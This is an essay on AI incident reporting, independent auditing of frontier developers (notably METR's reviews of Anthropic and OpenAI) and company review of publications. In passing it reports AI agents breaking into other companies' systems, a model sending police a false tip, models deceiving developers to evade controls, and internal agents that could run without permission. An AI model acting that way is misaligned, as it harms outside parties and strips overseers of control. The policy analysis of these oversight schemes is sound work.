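Members would report whenever an AI system got into somebody else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission to be there. They would also report certain near misses. A company would have to report an incident even if it had thought the agent was in a simulation. According to the draft, as quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

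Cybersecurity Dive and Axios give the main deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warn the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual account, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints |
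| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them, including tests and configurations that anyone could reuse. The 30-day account would matter most to the general public, but its exceptions are wide enough that a cautious lawyer could find a reason to delay almost any account.

Government agencies could join only as "non-controlling observers". In September the Linux Foundation took over the whole alliance from Nvidia so that no single vendor would steer it, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a current request for comments that month. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had carried out the summer's break-ins, were not members when the draft appeared. Both support another Linux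 Foundation project, on fixing flaws in open-source software, so they are evidently willing to cooperate on some things.

### What California collects and what it will publish

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes incident reporting mandatory. A frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

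The law requires very little detail. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain-language description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The public can also submit reports through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers also send Cal OES confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

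SB 53 exempts the reports, including those from employees it protects, from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them with a records request. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first weigh trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) notes that even lawmakers may receive redacted copies.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual public report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

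The first edition may contain very little, because the threshold for a critical safety incident is high. The definition covers loss of control or theft of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke deception. A state official told a hearing in August that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anybody was complying with the law.

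GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI policy think tank, recommends that compulsory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. In October, federal agencies took a step in that direction with voluntary guidance that sets up channels for telling the government about near misses. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident.

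Reporting deadlines depend on companies noticing what their models have done. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. Under a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery, that report would have been on time, because the deadline doesn't count the months before Anthropic noticed.

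### How far the aviation comparison holds

SAFE's backers cite ASRS as their model, but their descriptions better fit a crash investigation. The Linux Foundation presents ASRS as a way to analyse and respond to flight accidents. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the software around an AI agent is its "flight recorder" and that experts could learn from the recordings. Crash investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board use flight recorders and have legal powers to obtain them. ASRS collects reports that individuals choose to write, mostly about events that ended well. SAFE would combine the confidentiality of ASRS with the evidence-keeping of a crash investigation, which creates legal problems.

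Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, which may show what engineers knew and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A company that voluntarily shows outsiders its lawyers' advice also generally loses the right to withhold it. NASA avoids the problem by destroying its originals, but SAFE's members would have to preserve prompts, credentials and records of everything the agent did. According to Axios, the draft has no safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that come forward.

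Nvidia responds that security teams already share sensitive information and will keep doing so. Julien Soriano, one of its vice presidents, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But cybersecurity is a weaker precedent than this suggests. Companies there have had liability protection for most of the past decade, and some reportedly stopped sharing when it lapsed in 2025.

Congress could limit the use of AI incident reports in lawsuits, as it did for hospitals' reports. A 2005 law lets hospitals send analyses of medical errors to specialised safety organisations and keeps most of that material out of lawsuits, but courts can still obtain the patient's medical record. A similar law for AI could protect the analysis a company sends to SAFE but not the underlying logs.

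Justin Philip Flores, who commented on Accascina's essay, thought it would be hard to persuade voters to accept immunity for AI companies after a summer of escaped agents. But pilots get no immunity for accidents. A matching offer to AI companies would cover unintended near misses that they reported within days, and it would exclude cases where an agent had broken into another company. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours on a small scale. They could lead companies to report more near misses, but the break-ins that SAFE mainly concerns would still need compulsory reporting.

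Flores raised a second objection, and I's harder to answer.

Air traffic controllers can see aircraft without waiting for a report, so a pilot who strays has reason to think somebody noticed. Nobody outside an AI company can watch its internal tests, so a company that keeps quiet about a near miss will usually get away with it. A promise not to punish gives a company little reason to report if it does not expect to be caught. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record, "rather than no system at all".

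Accascina's own criticism is that he found no equivalent in the SAFE draft to NASA, a public body that receives reports without having a commercial stake in them. The draft builds the system around the participating organisations, and he worries that these companies will settle what counts as an incident before anyone else has a say. He would like bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations to help define the categories and spread the lessons, without seeing the confidential reports. The company involved could correct errors in a published lesson but could not decide alone whether to publish it. The Linux Foundation says that SAFE would have independent governance and that no single vendor or industry segment would control its findings. This addresses the danger of one company dominating, but less clearly addresses the interests that the companies share.

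A neutral recipient may not be enough, either. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part in the Federal Railroad Administration's scheme, which copied ASRS and was also run by NASA. They expect similar difficulty with AI developers, who compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Each railroad had to sign up before its workers could use the scheme, whereas pilots can report to NASA without their airline's permission. An AI scheme that took reports directly from engineers would not need companies' consent, but a law would first have to override the engineers' confidentiality agreements.

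None of the AI schemes clearly covers a report from the engineer whose managers cut short the hacking test. No agent misbehaved, so her report falls outside SAFE's listed events and the federal definition of a control incident, and far below California's threshold. FLARE-AI accepts reports of hazards as well as incidents, but its questions are about flaws in AI systems. ASRS would accept the aviation equivalent, such as a mechanic's report that a supervisor had skipped part of an inspection to get a plane out on time.

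### Five companies and two harmless details

There are so few frontier developers that even an exact copy of ASRS would have difficulty hiding the source of a report. Suppose the engineer reported to such a body, and its editors prepared this summary: "Shortly before a May launch, a developer stopped a ten-day hacking test on day four. The test was running on rented computers." Five companies could be the source, and anyone who follows the industry knows these facts about them.

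| Company | Launched a model in May | Rents its computers |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | No |
| E | No | No |

The launch date fits only C and D, and the rented computers fit only A, B and C, so the two details together identify C. Neither detail was secret, and an editor who checked them one at a time would have seen no problem.

Pilots who report incidents are harder to identify than AI companies because there are so many pilots. If each detail in a report fits about half the possible sources, two details narrow a pool of 100,000 pilots to 25,000, and it takes about 17 to narrow it to one. With five AI companies, two such details leave, on average, only one possible company besides the actual source.

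The editors could remove both details here without losing the lesson, but readers might still identify C from what they already know. If a reporter had written in April that C was bringing its launch forward, a summary that blamed a changed launch date would be enough to point to C. The other companies could also give C away by truthfully denying that the story was about them.

The engineer has more to fear than her company does. Perhaps eight people, including her managers, knew that the plan was for ten days. Even if the summary left out the company's name, her managers could still work out which of the eight had written to the editors.

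One remedy is to wait for more reports and publish a total, such as "three of five developers cut a safety test short this year". This would hide which three they were and tell legislators more than a single anecdote could. A customer choosing between C and D would still learn nothing about either. The editors would also need reports from three companies before publishing anything, which might take years. California's annual summary will have the same problem if only one company has an incident to report.

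## The case for outside reviewers who see the secrets and report publicly

People can't use an anonymous lesson about a shortened safety test to decide whether to trust a particular company. If the company lets a trusted outside body see confidential material, that body can publish conclusions that name the company while keeping the evidence secret. Investors already depend on such an arrangement. They don't see a company's ledgers, but they can read an auditor's signed opinion on whether the published accounts are fair.

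Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want the same for frontier developers in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that asking companies to publish more will never be enough, because many details of how a company keeps its models safe should stay confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Outsiders are also right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework". An independent expert with access to the non-public evidence would deal with both problems.

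Some developers now make this argument themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

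The fullest record of such reviews comes from METR, the non-profit where Beth Barnes works. METR relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, so a company that dislikes its findings can't cut its funding. However, the companies do give METR a great deal of free use of their models, and any of them can end its access.

### OpenAI's right of approval

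In August 2025 METR assessed whether GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, could pose catastrophic risks. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and added that no other report on its website had needed approval. METR's Lucas Sato later wrote that what was cut included details of a questionnaire, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and background on an interim report METR had given OpenAI. He wrote that the cuts did not affect the report's conclusions or tone.

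OpenAI asked for a more awkward cut in another review that year. METR had examined how OpenAI tested whether somebody could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, for dangerous purposes. METR made 17 recommendations, marked six as urgent, and later judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six. OpenAI had only partly carried out the sixth, which was to state clearly what results would put a model in its "High" category for dangerous abilities. When METR discussed OpenAI's response to that recommendation, it mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the mention. METR removed it and told readers about the removal in a footnote.

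The footnote makes the cut much less harmful, because readers know that the draft and the paper differed and that METR thought the difference worth mentioning. The difference concerned the one urgent point where METR found OpenAI's answer incomplete. Readers still don't know whether OpenAI dropped a clear threshold or just a badly worded paragraph.

### Reading Anthropic's unredacted reports

Anthropic tried a different arrangement in the same year. It had written its own report on whether two of its models might do serious harm on their own initiative, and it gave METR the full text along with the version it planned to publish. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions as well as the argument, on four points:

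1. how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind
2. whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
3. whether the cuts struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
4. whether anything removed mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the cuts small and reasonable. Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so METR could assure readers that nothing was missing elsewhere. METR still asked for a summary of one redacted passage, about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models, and Anthropic added a description.

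METR also checked some of what Anthropic told it. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that Anthropic had held back nothing researchers would consider essential, and asked that Anthropic's own staff be able to read the answers. It then sought interviews with employees who had not yet seen the answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat system, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. When METR asked for details about one answer, on how Anthropic had trained the models, Anthropic investigated, found evidence against that answer and revised parts of its report. METR could not publish the answers themselves.

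Showing the answers to employees is a clever safeguard. A reviewer could ask whether the company had finished every safety test it planned, a question missing from METR's list. The engineer's managers, who stopped a ten-day hacking test on day four, would then have to admit to the missing six days or lie in a document she could read.

Anthropic fixed many of the faults that METR pointed out before either document appeared. Partly for that reason, METR's published review lists 12 issues, down from 23 in an earlier version. The public got a better report from Anthropic but couldn't see how good it had been before METR read it. METR (2026) addressed this in March by publishing two reviews of Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. One covers the report as METR first received it, and the other covers a revised version. METR recommends reading the first.

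A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. A separate Anthropic report from February 2026 contained no specific redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR (2026) did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

### Four companies, one public report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR wanted to know whether AI agents used inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, and concluded that on a small scale they plausibly could. The work went through five steps:

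1. Each company answered a questionnaire and gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw record of their reasoning.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response to their comments, but no company had the right to approve or block the report.
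5. METR added a redaction statement, a public note on whether the material that companies had removed mattered to its conclusions.

METR stated in May that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement can be very useful. Suppose the engineer's company let METR in and then struck out the planned length of the hacking test. Readers would see four days of testing and no alarming results, but METR could use a redaction statement to warn them that the company had removed something important. They wouldn't know what, but they would know not to take much comfort from the four days.

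METR acknowledged weaknesses in this process. Any company could leave silently at any point before approving the release of its non-public information, so readers of a report on four companies can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. The companies with the worst results have the strongest reason to leave. If 100 companies were reviewed, 20 had a serious problem, and half of those 20 dropped out, readers would see 90 reviews, ten of them reporting a serious problem. They would conclude that one company in nine has a serious problem, when the true figure is one in five.

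The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so other interesting details were removed without a note. METR also needs good relations with the companies, and one reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR admitted that this need affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question.

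That comment is fair, and METR's own secrecy rules add to the difficulty. METR (2026) tells its staff not to comment on AI companies from non-public information. Outside official publications, they should avoid saying even in general terms that no company is close to managing some task. They must also be careful not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, because a listener could work out from this what it does have. These rules are sensible for people who hold several rivals' secrets, but they mean that every expert who becomes a reviewer can no longer speak freely.

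### Six reviewers inside Anthropic

METR did its next piece of work for OpenAI on worse terms than the May report. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team again had to approve the text. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

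In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, but Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A smaller review published the same month still followed older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text but redacted nothing.

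The new access produced its first big result on 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, which they did. To protect confidential information that could speed up other developers, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

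| Published | Subject | What the company could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Approve or block the text | Questionnaire details, extracts of reasoning, some background |
| 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | Approve or block the text | A mention of a confidential draft |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's sabotage report | Review the text before release | Nothing |
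| May 2026 | Four companies | Withhold non-public facts about itself, or leave | Supporting details, some without a note |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Approve or block the text | Nothing that changed METR's conclusions |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's risk report, section on misalignment | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| November 2026 | The speed of Anthropic's research | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

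Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, although it could have vetoed everything, but it removed a great deal from the November one. This is probably because the October review drew only on a report that Anthropic had already written, whereas the November team had worked inside the company. Deeper access gives reviewers stronger evidence for their conclusions, but more of that evidence is secret.

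The conclusion reached ordinary news readers through an Associated Press story, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the text METR saw was just below a factor of two, and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

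The public wording was accurate on that measure, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers little idea of how close to two the figure was. Only somebody who had read both versions could point this out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. This is the best evidence so far that an intermediary can tell the public something a company would leave out of its own report.

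Ajeya Cotra raised a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), about six weeks before METR published these findings. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Financial auditors can apply detailed rules, and two competent auditors will usually read the same ledger in much the same way. But Cotra argued that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and that companies don't make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute.

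The November assessment supports this. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment in a case where another expert might disagree. Letting a second team read the same evidence separately and publish its own conclusion would partly address this problem. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but having several reviewers helps here only if they examine the same evidence.

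### The Facebook and Instagram election studies

Meta made a similar bargain with university researchers before the 2020 American election. They would study how Meta's platforms, Facebook and Instagram, affected voters, using data that outsiders normally never see. Meta did not pay the academics, who registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the text of the papers. Meta could ask for changes to protect users' privacy or meet its legal obligations, but not because it disliked a result. According to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), the researchers had full independence throughout.

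The project also had a rapporteur, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who watched the work and reported on it publicly. When the first papers came out in 2023, Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views* reports that Meta had generally kept its promises. But Wagner argued that nobody should copy the arrangement, because the academics had only "independence by permission" from Meta, a phrase he discussed in an interview with Tech Policy Press.

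Meta could influence what the public heard in several ways without editing the papers. In University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner said Meta's researchers expected experiments on users' feeds to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the results added to research finding little evidence that the platforms' main features alone cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press reported that the academics disagreed with the company's account of their work.

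A more serious dispute followed in September 2024, when a group that included researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst published a critique in the journal Science of one of the studies, which had compared people who saw Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with people who saw posts in chronological order. During the study, Meta made dozens of emergency changes to the usual feed to limit misinformation around the election. The critics argued that the usual feed therefore contained less misinformation than normal, so the study could have made the algorithm look less harmful than it is. The researchers who ran the study defended their findings. The press had reported some of the changes in 2020, so Meta had not kept them all secret.

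Like the academics, reviewers of AI companies control what they write but not what they are measuring. METR's four-company assessment covered one month, from 16 February to 16 March, and a company that knows the dates could be unusually careful until the reviewers leave.

### Reviewers with legal powers

A law could give outside reviewers access without the developer's permission. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, both government bodies, started out by testing models under voluntary agreements, which a company could decline. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and fine a company that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Commission must still protect trade secrets, so the Act doesn't settle how much inspectors can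 publish.

Brundage and colleagues would rather build up a profession of private auditors, overseen by a public body. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody in AI was then doing better than this. The second level requires more access and covers the company as a whole, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. METR's arrangement, with desks inside Anthropic, probably comes closer to this level. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that mattered, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at either of the top two levels.

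The proposal also addresses several of the weaknesses that METR listed. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Each finding would come with conditions and lapse once they no longer held, which would help when a company behaves well for only a month. The public would get a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would read the full report. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, so they have an interest in the idea.

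Payment is harder to fix. Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, and the danger became clear in 2001 with the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts while earning even more from Enron for consulting than for the audit. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, and they call for exploring ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. METR avoids the problem by taking no fees, but donations may not cover a yearly audit of every frontier developer.

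Companies have so far mostly made promises. Anthropic, for example, signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers covered by the law won't be able to opt out of the process, as participants in METR's pilot could.

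An audit's findings depend a good deal on the standards the auditor applies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that these should include the company's own published safety policy. If the engineer's employer had promised ten days of hacking tests in its policy, the missing six days would become an audit finding that names the company. A company that wanted to avoid this could promise "appropriate" testing without specifying the number of days.

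## The case for company-approved publication

An auditor can hold a company to its safety policy only because the company has published it. Some people want developers to publish much more, including papers, test results, accounts of incidents and essays by staff, with the company approving each text first.

Supporters of company-approved publication point out that a developer has the logs, the test data and the staff who can explain them. It can publish a 200-page technical report, while an outside reviewer may get a few weeks of access and a departing employee has only her memory. The company is also better placed to judge what a detail could reveal. An engineer who knows one part of a system may think a paragraph is harmless when a colleague in security knows that it completes a set of dangerous instructions. A company can also be held responsible for its mistakes, unlike an anonymous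 source. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models.

Events in December 2026 support the point about dangerous details. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Few people would want a single employee to decide what to disclose about such weaknesses.

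Events that same week also showed that clearance can delay useful information. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged a faster switch to newer cryptography. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the companies' statement explaining who had found the weaknesses and why the newer standards were safe came three days later, after conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The methods had to stay secret, but it is less clear that the reassurance had to wait.

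### What happens to a draft

In a typical publication review, the author sends the draft to a manager, who may pass it on to research leaders, lawyers, security staff and the communications team. Some reasons for changing or blocking a text are easy to defend, such as protecting users' privacy or correcting errors. Protecting trade secrets is harder to defend, because what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, according to a source in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Objections to tone are even harder to defend, because they can apply to accurate sentences.

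Companies rarely publish their rules for approving publications, but OpenAI set out some of its own in June 2026, when it invited outside economists to study how people use its products. OpenAI (2026) offered each project a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for an assistant. The economists sign a confidentiality agreement but design and analyse the study independently. They must then submit any publication to OpenAI, which reviews it for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The invitation doesn't give a deadline for this review or describe an appeal process, but OpenAI calls the terms preliminary, so the contracts may be clearer.

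An author who disagrees with a company's reviewers can usually appeal only to somebody more senior at the same company. In late 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on the ethics of AI, to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and wrote that she would arrange to leave if Google didn't tell her. Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work and that the team had submitted it too late for a proper review. The paper came out the following year. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a further review for papers on "sensitive topics", and that a manager had told researchers working on another paper to "take great care to strike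 a positive tone".

### The cleared account of the atomic bomb

On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US Army released a detailed history of how the bomb was made. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had commissioned it the year before from Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who worked on the project. Groves expected many questions and wanted to settle in advance what people could say. Scientists could talk about anything in the Smyth Report, but Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked "severe penalties under the Espionage Act".

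Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worked out rules for what the report could include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be really useful to scientists. It also had to be safe to release, for example because competent scientists already knew it or because a small group of them could discover it in a college laboratory within a year.

Nuclear physics easily met the rules for release, since physicists had already been publishing on fission in 1939, but most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering did not. The report left out implosion, the method of setting off the Nagasaki bomb by squeezing a ball of plutonium. Readers therefore learned much more about the physicists than about the chemists and engineers who had built and run enormous factories. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz traces the popular image of the bomb as a triumph of theoretical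 physics largely to these rules. The spending suggests a different picture, since Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the weapon, received about 4% of the project's money, while the factory sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford received more than 80%.

A secrecy rule determined which facts people read, and they took those facts for the whole story. Smyth did not need to write anything false for this to happen, and Groves does not seem to have wanted to flatter physicists.

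The report still did a lot of good. Princeton University Press sold more than 100,000 copies, and Americans had a serious technical account to draw on when they argued about who should control atomic energy. Some officials thought Groves had revealed too much, and the Soviet Union soon published a translation. No individual scientist could have released so much detail without going to prison.

### Former spies and their manuscripts

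The CIA makes its officers promise that, for the rest of their lives, they will submit anything they write about intelligence for review. In 1977 Frank Snepp, who had served in Saigon, published *Decent Interval*, a bitter account of how the agency had abandoned Vietnamese colleagues, without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets. But in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court ruled six to three, without hearing oral argument, that he had to hand over everything he earned from the book because he had broken his promise.

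A former CIA officer who does submit a text for review has some protection. The agency may cut only classified information. The author can appeal to a senior official and then to a federal court, although judges usually defer to the agency on what is secret. An appeals court said in 1972 that the agency should answer within 30 days.

In practice, review often takes far longer. The CIA received 43 submissions in 1977 and more than 8,000 in 2015. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, waited 11 months for a decision on his book. Mark Fallon, a former Navy investigator, wrote a book against torture, which the Defense Department took about eight months to review and cut in 113 places. They and three other former officials sued, arguing that the agencies' standards were vague and that the reviewers had no firm deadlines. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled against them, relying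 on *Snepp*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year.

Delay matters even if the reviewers cut nothing, because a book about a current controversy may come out after the controversy is over. Reviewers can also make mistakes that take years to correct. The CIA demanded so many cuts from a 2011 book by Ali Soufan, an FBI interrogator who criticised the CIA's brutal methods, that even the words "I" and "me" disappeared from some scenes. Soufan published the restored text in 2020.

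An AI company's review is looser than the CIA's because employees can stop submitting drafts once they leave. While they work there, however, the company can object to a draft for reasons besides secrecy, and they can't appeal its decision to a judge.

### Complaints from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Miles Brundage, who later led the auditing proposal described above, left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years there. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people would take his warnings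 more seriously if he did not work for a company that might profit from hype.

Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that Brundage had complained of increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say. This goes further than Brundage's post, which describes friction and lost time but does not accuse OpenAI of suppressing any particular finding. Altman was among those who commented on a draft. That may have been a courtesy, but readers can't know whether a more critical version existed. Meyer also recalls that Altman had earlier berated Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

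In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had interviewed seven current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals and that some papers had to wait six months. Such a delay protects a commercial lead without hiding anything permanently. But management also reportedly blocked some papers outright, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. It stopped others that revealed flaws in competitors' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed and said it still shared a great deal of research.

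The accounts are anonymous and second-hand. If they are right, the most worrying cases are the papers about Gemini's weaknesses, because keeping those secret protected little besides the product's reputation.

In December 2025 WIRED reported a similar dispute involving OpenAI's economists. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, WIRED's sources said OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing unwelcome findings, such as data on how many jobs AI might replace. At least two people quit over the dispute. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team was in effect becoming the company's advocacy arm, then went to work for METR. The team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public and political affairs. In a reply quoted in CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers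 Who Quit Argue* (2025), OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope.

OpenAI has since published a fair amount on the subject. *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, which it published in April 2026, covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs. The study put 18% of those jobs, or about 27 million, at relatively higher risk in the near term. Morningstar reported this as pushback against gloomier forecasts, but the same figure could have supported a much more alarming headline. In *The “How” and “Why”*, OpenAI's economists say they measure layoffs, among other things, and acknowledge that they can't be "the sole source of truth".

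OpenAI took its most useful step in October 2026, when it published *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* with data that anyone can download on how consumers in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work. OpenAI chose what to measure and release, but economists who use only this data don't need to show OpenAI their conclusions. The company has also started a platform for essays. In one of them, *The future of the firm*, two employees, Asirvatham and Mokski, ask whether AI will widen pay gaps and state that they speak for themselves and not for OpenAI.

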